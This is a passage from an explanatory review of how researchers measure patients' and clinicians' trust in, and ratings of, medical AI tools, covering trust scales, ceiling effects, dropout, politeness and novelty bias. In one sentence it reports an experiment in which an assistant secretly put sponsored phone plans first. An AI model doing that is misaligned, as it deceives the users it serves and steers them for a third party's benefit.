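Ten experts in fields such as medicine, psychology and human-computer interaction rated how relevant each statement was. The researchers kept a statement only if at least nine of the ten considered it relevant, so they dropped 18 of the 28. All 18 had passed the software check, which is a good reason not to rely on software for this step. Thirty lay people then checked the wording of the remaining ten statements. All 30 found eight of them clear, and at most two people had trouble with either of the others.

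Five of the final statements measure trust, such as "I believe the AI's advice will help me make good health decisions." The other five measure distrust, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks." Both examples are partly opinions about the quality of the advice, so the criticism of older scales still partly applies to TAIGHA. Other items, such as one about feeling comfortable following the advice, come closer to measuring willingness.

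The main test involved 385 people in the UK, with an average age of 30. Each person went through the same steps:

1. They read one of 27 descriptions of symptoms, based on real cases.
2. They chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor within days, and looking after the problem at home.
3. They read advice on the case from o3, another OpenAI model.
4. They chose again from the same three options.
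5. They filled in TAIGHA, the Jian survey and several other questionnaires.

People answered the items in each group very consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for trust and 0.93 for distrust. This consistency doesn't show that the items measure trust, since people would also answer consistently if asked in five ways whether they like chatbots. Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that very similar items cover a narrow subject.

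As with the Jian survey, separate scores for trust and distrust described the answers better than a single score. The correlation between the two underlying factors was −0.84, so knowing how much someone trusted the advice was almost, but not quite, enough to work out how much they distrusted it.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the wording. Every trust statement is favourable to the AI and every distrust statement is unfavourable, so people who tend to agree with any statement will score higher on both. This can make trust and distrust look more separate than they are. Still, reporting both scores takes no extra effort and can be informative. For example, if citing medical sources makes people less worried about advice but no more willing to follow it, a combined score would hide the difference.

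### Trust scores and following the advice

Kopka and colleagues compared trust with behaviour in the 146 people whose first choice differed from the AI's recommendation. The other 239 had already chosen what the AI went on to recommend, so nobody could tell whether the advice influenced them. The researchers counted switching to the AI's recommendation as reliance.

People with higher TAIGHA trust scores were more likely to switch, with a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was 0.24 for the Jian survey and 0.07 for a questionnaire on people's general propensity to trust technology. Squaring 0.35 gives about 0.12, so a straight-line relationship with the TAIGHA score accounts for about 12% of the variation in who followed the advice.

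The last two columns of this table express the same correlations another way, because twelve per cent can sound like almost nothing. These columns are an illustration, not results from the study. They assume that half of all people follow the advice and that trust scores form a bell curve both among those who follow it and among those who don't.

| Measure | Correlation with following the advice | Variance in common | More trusting half who follow | Less trusting half who follow |
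|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust | 0.35 | 12% | 65% | 35% |
| Jian survey | 0.24 | 6% | 60% | 40% |
| Propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | 0.5% | 53% | 47% |

A correlation of 0.35 is therefore useful for comparing groups but predicts individual behaviour poorly. About a third of the less trusting people would follow the advice anyway, and about a third of the more trusting people would not. General attitudes to technology predict behaviour hardly better than chance, which is a reason not to use surveys of the public to predict what patients will do with a specific tool.

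TAIGHA's trust score had a correlation with behaviour 0.11 higher than the Jian survey's, but with only 146 people, that difference could be due to chance. The plausible range for the correlation is 0.20 to 0.49 for TAIGHA and 0.09 to 0.39 for the Jian survey. TAIGHA's distrust score predicted behaviour less well than its trust score in this test, with a correlation of only −0.19.

The participants also answered the trust questions after deciding whether to follow the advice, so someone who had just switched to the AI's recommendation may have reported more trust to be consistent. To show that trust predicts behaviour, researchers would need to measure trust before the decision. The participants were deciding about a case on a screen, so a wrong choice had no consequences for them.

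The most serious limitation for safety is that switching to the AI's recommendation counted as reliance whether or not the recommendation was right. Suppose an AI tells 100 people with dangerous symptoms to stay at home. The 50 who trust it most follow the advice, and the other 50 go to hospital. Trust and reliance would be strongly correlated, but the people who stayed at home would be in danger. So the test gives some evidence that TAIGHA measures something related to following advice, but no evidence that people's trust was well placed. Testing that would require comparing people's trust in right and wrong advice, as some experiments do by deliberately giving wrong advice.

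### Why intentions look so much more predictable

Other studies report much stronger results for trust questionnaires, usually because the studies measure what people say they would do. McGrath and colleagues had 270 people read a story in which a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical diagnosis app performed either well or badly. The readers then filled in the Jian survey and rated statements about whether they would follow the system's recommendation. For the medical app, a statistical model that included trust scores, demographics and whether the app had performed well explained 88% of the variance in these intentions.

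The gap between 88% and 12% has several likely causes. "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are nearly the same statement, and people answered both within minutes of each other. The stories also contrasted good AI with bad AI, which pushed trust and intentions up or down together. In the TAIGHA test, all the advice came from one model, and people had already made their own choice, which they would have to give up to follow different advice. Showing that a questionnaire predicts intentions is therefore a poor substitute for testing it against behaviour.

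Research on other kinds of automation also suggests a weak link between trust and behaviour. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and how much they depended on it, and found that the correlation was, on average, "quite low". In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence as reliability increased. If medical AI follows the same pattern, a developer who improves a tool should expect patients' behaviour to change less than their trust ratings.

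A questionnaire can measure trust well and still predict behaviour weakly, because people also act on what they already know, how ill they feel and whether they can get an appointment. Kopka and colleagues recommend measuring behaviour alongside trust whenever possible. However, *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) notes that perceived trust has received more attention than trust that people demonstrate through their actions.

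### When a clinician's high score is a bad sign

Some trust questionnaires, such as TrAAIT, are designed for clinicians, but some studies give clinicians general ones. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, a survey of nurses, used an eight-item scale of trust in AI that includes the item "I would rely on AI without hesitation." The scale's alpha among the nurses was 0.94, as high as TAIGHA's.

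A nurse who strongly agrees with that item gets the highest trust score on it. But a nurse who never hesitates will also act on the AI's mistakes, and checking for mistakes is part of the job, so strong disagreement may be the better-calibrated answer. If a hospital used this item to judge a training course that taught nurses to be careful, it could wrongly conclude that the course had failed. Trust scores don't measure whether clinicians catch an AI's errors, so researchers have to test that separately.

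### Single questions and short scales

Many studies don't use any of these questionnaires. According to McGrath and colleagues, a 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues found 30 scales for trust in technology, but researchers most often wrote their own questions, and many used just one question. Kohn and colleagues warned that this weakens confidence in the findings and makes studies hard to compare.

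Healthcare also lacks robust standard questionnaires for measuring trust in digital tools. *A systematic review of consumers' and healthcare professionals' trust in digital healthcare* (2025), which covered 49 studies, attributes this to a poor understanding of what such trust consists of. Answers to a simple trust question are also ambiguous. When doctors in Boston agreed that they trusted the information from AMIE, they might have meant that the history was accurate, that it was complete, or only that it was good enough to start the appointment with.

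A validated questionnaire may no longer be valid after researchers reword it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers modified the original wording in more than half of publications on trust in AI, and they note that few check whether the new version still works. Even replacing "system" with "artificial intelligence" could change the answers, because people react differently to the two terms.

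A short questionnaire can be good enough if its items come from a longer, tested one. McGrath and colleagues cut the 12-item Jian survey to three items, which cover confidence in the AI, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. The short version is useful for measuring trust repeatedly during a task, when answering all 12 items every few minutes would disrupt the work. It distinguished good AI from bad about as well as the full survey did. But all three items are worded favourably, so it has no protection against acquiescence. It also has no item on honesty. In one experiment, people gave lower scores to an assistant that had secretly put sponsored phone plans first, but the short scale could not show that dishonesty was the reason.

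TAIGHA's short version has two trust items and two distrust items. Its trust score correlated with following the advice at 0.35, the same as the full version's, so the three extra trust items did not improve the prediction. When trust is a secondary outcome, the short version is a better choice than a home-made question and takes less than a minute. The full version makes more sense when trust is the main subject of the study. Neither version can replace a record of what people did and whether the advice was right.

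## Ceiling effects: how they arise and what they hide

Even a well-made questionnaire is of little use for comparing tools if nearly everyone chooses the top answer. Patients can think much more highly of one chatbot than another and still give both almost the same average rating. A simple model of how people choose an answer shows why this happens and roughly how much information is lost.

### Opinions and thresholds

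Suppose each patient's opinion of a chatbot can lie anywhere on a continuous line, but the form offers only five answers. Four thresholds divide the line into five segments, and each patient gives the answer for the segment that contains their opinion. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) call this a cumulative model in their tutorial *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* and consider it a natural description of many Likert items.

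Suppose the thresholds are at −2, −1, 0 and 1, and patients' opinions form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, in arbitrary units. A patient with an opinion of 0.3 answers 4. Patients with opinions of 1.2 and 3.2 both answer 5.

Each patient's rating is 1 plus the number of thresholds their opinion exceeds. If the mean opinion is 0, then 97.7% of patients are above −2, 84.1% above −1, 50% above 0 and 15.9% above 1, so the average rating is 1 + 0.977 + 0.841 + 0.5 + 0.159 = 3.48. The table gives the results for four mean opinions.

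| Mean opinion | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Mean rating | SD of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 6.7% | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.1% | 34.1% | 15.9% | 3.48 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 6.1% | 24.2% | 69.1% | 4.62 | 0.63 |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 13.6% | 84.1% | 4.82 | 0.45 |

Raising the mean opinion from −0.5 to 0 raises the mean rating by 0.48, but the same improvement from 1.5 to 2.0 raises it by only 0.20. Near the top of the scale, almost all patients have already passed the three lower thresholds, so the average rises mainly through patients who newly pass the highest one. Patients who were already above it still answer 5, even if they like the chatbot far more than before.

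### What goes missing near the top

A smaller difference is harder to detect. Ratings near the top also vary less from patient to patient, but this only partly offsets the difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement from −0.5 to 0, a study with two groups would need about 70 patients in each group, compared with about 120 for the improvement from 1.5 to 2.0.

Ceiling effects also weaken correlations, because they reduce the variation in ratings (glossary, *Floor and ceiling effects*). Suppose patients' opinions of a tool correlate at 0.40 with how closely they follow its advice. Their ratings would correlate with that behaviour at 0.38 if the mean opinion were 0, but at only 0.27 if it were 2.0. So when a study finds that very high ratings hardly predict behaviour, the scale may be part of the reason.

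Ceilings can also make an effect appear to differ between groups when it doesn't. Suppose a redesign improves opinions by half a point both among clinicians, who start at −0.5, and among patients, who start at 1.5. The clinicians' ratings go up by 0.48 and the patients' by 0.20, so a researcher who compares averages may report that the redesign worked more than twice as well for clinicians. Statisticians call a difference in effect between groups an interaction. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) demonstrates false interactions and several other errors that come from treating ordered answers as ordinary numbers.

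Before-and-after studies are especially vulnerable to ceiling effects, because anyone who starts with the top answer can't go up. When the mean opinion is 1.5, 69% of patients already start there. The evaluation of the HIV self-testing chatbot Your Path had this problem, since most people already had firm plans to seek services before they opened the chat.

Ceiling effects can also hide deterioration. If a software update lowered patients' mean opinion of a very popular assistant from 3.0 to 2.5, its average rating would fall only from 4.98 to 4.93, which a hospital would probably attribute to chance. Patient ratings are therefore a poor way to detect decline in a very popular tool.

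### The 15% rule

The usual warning sign of a ceiling effect is that more than 15% of respondents get the highest possible score. McHorney and Tarlov used this cut-off in *Individual-patient monitoring in clinical practice* (1995) to judge five health surveys that doctors might use to follow individual patients. They simply defined 1% to 15% at the top as acceptable and anything more as a failure. They worried that a patient with a perfect score can't show improvement, and that a doctor whose survey covers only severe problems may think someone with milder ones is perfectly healthy.

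Terwee and colleagues adopted the 15% figure in *Quality criteria were proposed for measurement properties of health status questionnaires* (2007). They based their criteria on existing guidelines and consensus within their research group, so the rule is a convention.

The 15% threshold is reasonable for scores that combine many items. On a ten-item scale, only people who give the top answer ten times reach the maximum, and if 15% of respondents do so, many others are probably close behind. But a single item fails even when answers spread evenly over five categories, because 20% of people are then at the top. In the worked example, a mean opinion of 0 puts 15.9% of patients at the top, so the item also fails, although the average is 3.48, well below the maximum.

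McHorney and Tarlov's own figures show the same pattern. In a research project on chronically ill patients, an average of 37% of people scored at the ceiling on the COOP charts, which are nine single questions with five possible answers each. The average was 23% on the SF-36, whose eight scores mostly combine several items.

Very long scales have the opposite problem, because people can crowd near the maximum without reaching it. *The patient enablement instrument for back pain* tested a 0-to-60 questionnaire on 261 people and found a ceiling effect of 2.7% by the classical count, but 29.9% by a method that accounts for the width of the scale.

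In the threshold model, the average rating reflects steadily less of an improvement in opinion as more patients give the top rating, with no abrupt change at 15% either. A further half-point improvement in opinion adds 0.45 to the average rating when 16% of patients are at the top, 0.30 when 50% are, and 0.11 when 84% are. How much of this loss a study can tolerate depends on the size of the difference that the researchers hope to find.

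Ayasse and Bocell, in *Does Our Instrument Include the Right Response Options*, reported in 2025 that the field still had no agreed threshold for a ceiling effect. They simulated 500 people answering questionnaires whose categories fitted the range of their opinions either well or badly, and measured the error in the total scores. The error depended on the share of people at the top of the scale, the number of categories and the number of items with lopsided answers. So for a single 5-point item, it makes more sense to publish the share at the top than to declare that the item passed or failed.

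### A chatbot with middling ratings

High ratings are common in this field but not inevitable. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an early prototype with 125 American adults who had at least mild symptoms of anxiety or depression. They used it for two weeks, with a target of an hour a week. Their first impressions averaged slightly above the midpoint on most items. About 40% gave neutral or negative answers when asked whether the chatbot deeply understood them, and about 65% did so when asked whether its replies were personal to them.

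After a week, most participants agreed that they trusted the chatbot to respond appropriately. But fewer than half agreed that they liked interacting with it, and fewer than 10% strongly agreed. Only about 40% found its responses helpful for their mental health. People complained that it kept asking the same questions, and one said it began every response with their name.

These ratings are less favourable than ED GOAL-AI's 94.5% for respectfulness but much more useful to a developer, because they identify a weakness to work on: the chatbot came across as safe and professional but impersonal. The ratings had room to rise or fall, so the researchers could see that scores for personalisation dropped between the first impression and the end of the first week. They changed the prototype between three successive groups of participants, and the second and third groups reported a better working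 relationship with it than the first. The changes may explain this improvement, although each group was made up of different people.

Because the ratings were spread out, the researchers could also look for relationships between ratings and health, which would have been very hard if nearly everyone had chosen the top answer. Participants whose first impression was that the replies were personal to them tended to improve more over the two weeks (correlation 0.29). Ratings of professionalism and of feeling understood also correlated with improvement (0.25 and 0.22), while the correlation for trust was small and not statistically significant. With seven ratings tested on a modest sample, some of this could be chance. There was also no comparison group, so it is unknown how much of the improvement was due to the chatbot.

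It is less clear why the ratings were so moderate. The prototype may have been mediocre. Over two weeks, participants may also have tired of repetition they would not have noticed in a five-minute conversation, and they came from a paid panel whose members are used to criticising apps. The researchers worked for the company developing the chatbot, so any pressure from their employer would have favoured higher ratings.

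People can also give moderate ratings to AI they have never used. In *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey of 312 people, acceptance averaged 2.90 on a scale from 1 to 4, and individual averages ranged from 1.33 to 4.00. The ratings varied enough for the researchers to detect a difference of only 0.2 between men and women.

### What researchers can still do with the answers they have

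The easiest remedy is to publish how many people chose each answer. This takes one line per item, works for any study that kept its data, and lets readers see a ceiling for themselves. The tele-emergency survey reports these counts for all 12 items.

Full counts can also prevent wrong conclusions about which group is higher. In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) imagine 100 Marines and 100 college students who report how often they feel sad, from 1 for "never" to 5 for "always". The students' average is higher, at 3.62 against 2.75. But more Marines than students are always sad (30 against 20) and more are never sad (40 against 5), so no average describes the difference properly. They advise checking first whether one group's answers are at least as high as the other's at every level of the scale, and comparing averages only if they are.

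The more ambitious remedy is ordinal regression, which estimates the thresholds and the underlying opinions from the counts in all five categories. With enough data from the worked example, it would show a half-point improvement near the top as well as in the middle, and the false interaction between clinicians and patients would disappear. Few researchers use it. Liddell and Kruschke looked at articles mentioning "Likert" in three psychology journals, and every one that analysed ordered answers had treated them as ordinary numbers. This practice is often defended when several items are averaged into one score, but averaging did not solve the problem in their tests.

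Jones (2021) notes that standard regression often loses little when a scale has five or more levels, but adds that recent work has shown it can lead to serious errors. The worked example shows that averages are adequate for a tool with middling ratings but misleading for one with very high ratings. The half-point improvement equals 0.48 standard deviations of the ratings in the middle of the scale, which is nearly right, but only 0.36 near the top.

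Another simple option is a rank-based test, which ignores the distances between answers. According to the introductory text *Ordinal Models*, such tests use too little of the information in the data and don't extend well to more complicated studies.

Average ratings can even rank two tools in the wrong order when opinions of one are more divided than opinions of the other. Liddell and Kruschke call this an inversion. The next table uses the same thresholds as before.

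| | Mean opinion | SD of opinions | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 1.5 | 1 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 6.1% | 24.2% | 69.1% | 4.62 |
| Tool B | 2.0 | 2 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 15.0% | 69.1% | 4.44 |

Patients think better of tool B on average, but tool A gets the higher mean rating. An ordinal model that allows the spread of opinion to differ between the tools would rank B higher.

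That may be the wrong result to act on for a medical tool. B's lead comes entirely from patients whose opinions lie above the top threshold. The form did not record how far above, so the model estimates it by assuming that opinions follow a bell curve. If B's admirers are no more enthusiastic than A's, B's lead disappears. Nearly 7% of patients gave B a 1 or a 2, compared with under 1% for A, and these figures don't depend on the bell curve assumption. A hospital choosing between the two should find out what happened to those patients before it looks at either average.

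Ordinal regression also cannot recover information that the form never collected. If every patient gives both tools a 5, no analysis of the ratings can distinguish the tools. To detect the improvement from 1.5 to 2.0, ordinal regression would still need about 115 patients in each group, only slightly fewer than the 120 needed to compare averages.

### What only works before the study starts

Researchers who expect high ratings can change the form so that fewer people reach the top. For example, they can use labels that leave more room for praise, such as "poor", "fair", "good", "very good" and "excellent", with one unfavourable answer instead of two. In the model, this moves the thresholds up. If all four moved up by two points, to 0, 1, 2 and 3, the improvement from 1.5 to 2.0 would raise the average rating by 0.48, as much as an equal improvement in the middle of the old scale. However,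 researchers would learn less about why unhappy patients are unhappy, because most of them would give the same answer.

Extra categories help only if they divide a range where many respondents fall. Adding a threshold at 2, which splits the old top answer in two, nearly doubles the measured effect of the same improvement, from 0.20 to 0.39. Adding one at −3 leaves it unchanged because hardly anyone falls that low. The 0-to-10 scale used in the mock end-of-life consultations left enough room at the top for a better script to score higher.

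In *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence*, healthcare professionals rated accuracy by choosing from six labels. The top two were "mostly correct" and "completely correct". For medical advice, the gap between those two can matter more than the rest of the scale.

Harder items work much like higher thresholds. Most patients will agree that a chatbot was polite, but fewer will agree that every reply fitted what they had just said or that they never had to repeat themselves. In the wellness pilot, the item on personalisation was much harder than the one on trust, and it was also one of the items that predicted improvement. However, a harder item may measure something else. "I would rather talk to this chatbot than to a nurse" will lower ratings, but it also measures what patients think of nurses.

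The most powerful remedy is to ask people to try both tools and say which they prefer. A preference has no ceiling, since someone who would give both tools a 5 can still choose between them. Suppose again that the mean opinions are 1.5 and 2.0, and that people's opinions of the two tools correlate at 0.5. About 69% of people would then prefer the better tool, and the same gap between two mediocre tools would produce the same figure. A study would need only about 50 people to detect this preference, partly because each person serves as their own comparison.

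The study of stroke leaflets had people rate leaflets and AI answers separately on a 5-point scale. Rating two tools this way keeps the advantage of having the same raters, but if both tools are popular, most people will still give each a 5. Also asking which one they prefer would avoid this problem.

Some situations rule out direct comparison. Few clinicians would ask a seriously ill patient to talk about death with two assistants in a row, and the second conversation would build on the first. Preferences are also only relative, so people may choose the better of two bad chatbots, or the one that falsely reassures them.

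### When almost everyone really is satisfied

When nearly all patients choose the top rating, that rating may be accurate. If a voice assistant treats nearly every patient with respect, nearly every patient should say so, and it would be wrong to redesign the form just to elicit complaints.

The objection is right that such a result can show that few people objected. That is worth knowing, particularly if the worry beforehand was that patients would find the tool offensive. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of patients. If none of 55 patients objected, the true rate of objection could still be around 5%, or higher if the patients who agreed to take part were the most willing.

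But a true ceiling hides differences between tools as much as a false one does. If the mean opinion of one assistant were 3 and that of another were 4, then 97.7% of patients would give the first the top answer and 99.9% would give it to the second. In a group of 55 patients, that is a difference of one person. Either result is evidence that patients accept the assistant, but not that they prefer it to the other.

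High answers can also be sincere but mistaken. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Development and psychometric validation of the hospitalized patients’ expectations for treatment scale*, asked 210 patients in a Beijing hospital what they expected from their stay. The average score was 86% of the maximum. Patients averaged 23.55 out of 25 on the five items about results, which included being cured, although they came from wards that mainly treat chronic diseases.

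Xiao and colleagues suspected a ceiling effect and wondered whether the patients' hopes were unrealistic. Part of the effect could also come from patients agreeing with every item. The only reverse-scored item, about needing long-term treatment afterwards, averaged 2.12 out of 5, so many patients seem to have expected both a cure and long-term treatment. Adding answer categories would not settle whether such hopes are justified. Xiao and colleagues suggest having doctors rate, on a matching scale, what the hospital stay can achieve.

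## Who answers, and under what conditions

A rating depends partly on who gives it, who asks for it and what the rater has heard about the tool. These influences can shift the average rating, and statistical analysis can rarely correct the shift. Several of them may have affected the ratings in a small pilot of an assistant for doctors.

*DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of DR. INFO, an AI system that searches medical literature and answers clinical questions with citations. In October 2025, 25 physicians and four medical students in Portugal used it for up to five working days and filled in a short diary after each day. On average, they rated it 4.27 out of 5 for saving them time that day and 4.16 for improving their clinical decisions. The study had no comparison group, and all nine authors work for Synduct, the company that makes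 DR. INFO.

The pilot's main weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that nobody independently checked whether DR. INFO's answers were right. The paper states that "physician satisfaction does not constitute evidence of clinical correctness". The researchers had tested the system separately on a benchmark of medical conversations, but the paper notes that this doesn't replace checking the answers doctors received during the pilot.

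### Volunteers

People who expect to like a tool are probably more willing to try it. All 29 participants in the DR. INFO pilot volunteered, and the paper doesn't report how many others could have taken part. Nearly all of those who described their habits already used clinical reference tools at least several times a week. As Corga da Silva and colleagues point out, such people can compare DR. INFO with established products, but they are also the doctors most at ease with looking up an answer on a screen during a working day.

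The mix of volunteers also affects the average rating. The four students rated time saving at 4.70, while the 12 attending physicians rated it at 4.03. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance, but a pilot with only students would have produced a higher average than one with only attending physicians. The students also used the tool largely for studying, where a wrong answer is less dangerous.

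The effect of volunteering on ratings is hard to study by experiment, because researchers can't collect ratings from people who refuse to give them, but it could be large. Suppose a hospital invites 100 patients to try a voice assistant, 60 agree, and 54 of those find it acceptable. The published figure would be 90%. If half of the 40 who declined would also have found it acceptable, the figure for all 100 would be 74%, and if none would have, it would be 54%.

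Nobody outside the team can do this calculation for the voice assistant ED GOAL-AI, because Rahman and colleagues don't report how many patients declined. Some may have declined because they disliked the idea of discussing death with a machine, which is an opinion that acceptability studies are meant to measure.

Researchers can remedy this with little effort by inviting every eligible person in order of arrival, publishing the number who declined, and asking those people for a one-line reason. How much the refusals matter depends on how the tool will be used. If a hospital will offer the assistant as an option, people who don't want it can ignore it, and the volunteers' ratings come from roughly the people who would use it. If the assistant will replace a nurse's questions for everyone, the ratings leave out the patients most likely to object.

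### People who stop answering

Volunteers can also drop out. In the DR. INFO pilot, 27 people filled in the diary on the first day and 12 on the fifth. The last column of this table is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations (SD) and does not appear in the paper.

| Day | People who answered | Mean rating for time saving | SD | Did anyone answer 1 or 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
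| 1 | 27 | 4.26 | 1.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 20 | 4.10 | 1.17 | Yes |
| 3 | 17 | 4.06 | 1.14 | Yes |
| 4 | 14 | 4.36 | 0.50 | No |
| 5 | 12 | 4.33 | 0.65 | No |

On each of the first three days, the answers were so spread out that at least one person must have chosen a rating below 3. On day four, the only answers that fit the published figures are nine 4s and five 5s. So the unfavourable ratings disappeared as the number of respondents fell. The dissatisfied users may have stopped filling in the diary, or they may have stayed and had better days, but the daily averages can't show which.

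Corga da Silva and colleagues report that ratings were stable over the five days, but they tested this on the ten people who answered every day, so the test can't detect a change caused by people leaving. They also compared the diary ratings of people who did and didn't complete the final questionnaire. The average ratings for time saving were 4.40 and 4.12 respectively. This difference was not statistically significant, but they acknowledge that the groups were too small to reveal a moderate one.

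The pilot's final questionnaire produced a Net Promoter Score of 81. In this measure, which comes from market research, people rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend a product. Those who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passives, and those who answer 0 to 6 are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it runs from −100 to 100.

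Sixteen of the 29 participants answered, of whom 13 were promoters, three were passives and none were detractors. The Net Promoter Score, which is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, was therefore 81. The score for the whole group depends on what the 13 people who didn't answer would have said.

| Assumption about the 13 who didn't answer | Promoters | Detractors | Score |
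|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 13 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 81 |
| All promoters | 26 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 90 |
| All passives | 13 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 45 |
| All detractors | 13 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 0 |

The paper publishes all of these figures except the 90, which is more than most pilots do. It calls the 45 a conservative estimate, which seems generous, since doctors who found the tool useless would be detractors and would have little reason to fill in a form about it. The score for all 29 lies somewhere between 0 and 90.

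The Net Promoter Score also hides differences between answers. If 16 people all answer 8, the score is 0, and it is also 0 if eight answer 10 and eight answer 0. A high score can also accompany serious complaints. DR. INFO scored 81, but when the 16 people who rated it wrote what they liked least, eight mentioned its slowness and six found its answers too general or superficial. Doctors can reasonably complain that a tool is slow and still believe it saves time compared with searching by hand, but a developer can learn much more from the complaints than from the score.

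Shorter forms and reminders reduce dropout, and a single question for people who leave would show whether they were dissatisfied or merely busy. Where answers are missing, researchers can calculate the best and worst cases, as in the table. The confidence interval for the time-saving rating, 3.97 to 4.57, cannot replace this calculation because it accounts for chance differences between people but not for the possibility that unhappy people answered less often.

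### Courtesy towards staff and developers

People often try to be helpful or polite to whoever is asking. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that reveal what a researcher hopes to find. Unlike acquiescence, these cues push answers toward the result the researcher seems to want.

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured the effect in 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India. In the first experiment, an interviewer showed 200 men the same music video on two identical phones. She told them that one phone used her new video player and asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. Fifty-six men correctly said they looked the same, 103 preferred the one on her player, and 41 preferred the other, a ratio of 2.5 to 1 in favor of her player.

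The ratio ranged from 1.7 to 1, when a local graduate student interviewed university students, to 5 to 1, when a foreign graduate student interviewed auto rickshaw drivers through a translator. The differences between these groups could have been due to chance in the first experiment. But in a second one, the drivers favoured the foreign interviewer's video significantly more than the local interviewer's.

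In the second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither video, four of 50 drivers preferred the bad one. When the foreign interviewer said the bad one was hers, 27 of 50 preferred it and 19 preferred the good one. University students were less influenced, but the number who chose the bad video still rose from one in 50 to ten in 50.

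The participants gave detailed reasons for their choices. One student said the interviewer's player had a better frame rate and less blur, although the two videos were identical. Dell and colleagues conclude that many participants had come to believe the interviewer's version was better and were not just being polite. If so, anonymous forms would solve only part of the problem, because these participants would give the same answer anonymously. Hiding which product the researcher made is more effective.

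These results can't be converted directly into points on a 5-point scale. The participants were all men, the interviewers were women, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the foreign interviewer's status from the effect of having a translator present. But the findings do matter for comparisons of medical tools. Asking patients which of two chatbots they prefer avoids a ceiling effect, but Dell's participants were also asked which of two products they preferred, and many chose the worse one.

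The conditions of medical AI studies often encourage participants to give polite answers. In the ED GOAL-AI study, research staff recruited the patients and stayed at the bedside during the conversation. Patients in an emergency department depend on the hospital and may not want to criticise its project. In the DR. INFO pilot, the company's own employees ran the study, and participants put their names on the forms. Four of the authors also hold posts in Portuguese hospitals, so some participants may have been rating a colleague's product.

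Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers distance themselves from the product and ask for facts instead of opinions. For DR. INFO, someone outside the company could have collected the answers under code numbers. The diary could have asked what the doctor looked up, how long it took and whether the doctor had to check another source. Software can record some of this directly, such as the time taken, so that politeness doesn't affect the result.

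### Novelty

A new tool can get higher ratings simply because people know it's new. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour or font and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers varied which product was labelled "new" and which one people tried first.

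In the pair with the strongest effect, 77% of people preferred the "new" version. The label raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%, which would turn a 4.0 into almost 4.3. For the chatbots, ratings depended on which version people preferred rather than directly on the label, and the preferred chatbot scored up to 11.6% higher than its twin. The effect also appeared among people who were more at ease with technology.

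People also missed their target 9.7% less often with the mouse labelled "new", perhaps because they paid more attention. So a short trial that measures behaviour can also make a new tool look better than it is, although Ma and colleagues found that the label changed preferences much more than performance.

A researcher comparing two chatbots can hide which is newer by calling them A and B, but this is impossible in a single-arm study of a tool nobody has seen before. The best protection in such a study is time, because users become less curious about the tool and more familiar with its faults. Corga da Silva and colleagues say that five days were too few to rule out a novelty effect for DR. INFO. Repeating the ratings after several months would help, provided that the researchers also track the people who have stopped using the tool.

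### Being told that AI was involved

Not every influence raises ratings. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults fictional advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements were identical except that some mentioned AI, and each person saw a randomly assigned version. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

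| What the advertisement mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating by a statistically significant amount. The drops were fairly small, from 0.14 points for competence to 0.46 for willingness to make an appointment. Even doctors who used AI only for paperwork were rated less empathetic, although paperwork software need not change how doctors treat patients and might free up time for patients. Participants apparently reacted more to AI in general than to any particular use of it.

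*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 1,030 people, again found lower ratings for doctors who said they used AI. Participants were also less willing to follow those doctors' treatment plans. The effect was stronger among participants under 45, which contradicts the common assumption that younger patients will accept AI more easily, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The comparison doctors said they never used AI. Some participants may have liked that, so the gap could combine a penalty for using AI with a reward for avoiding it.

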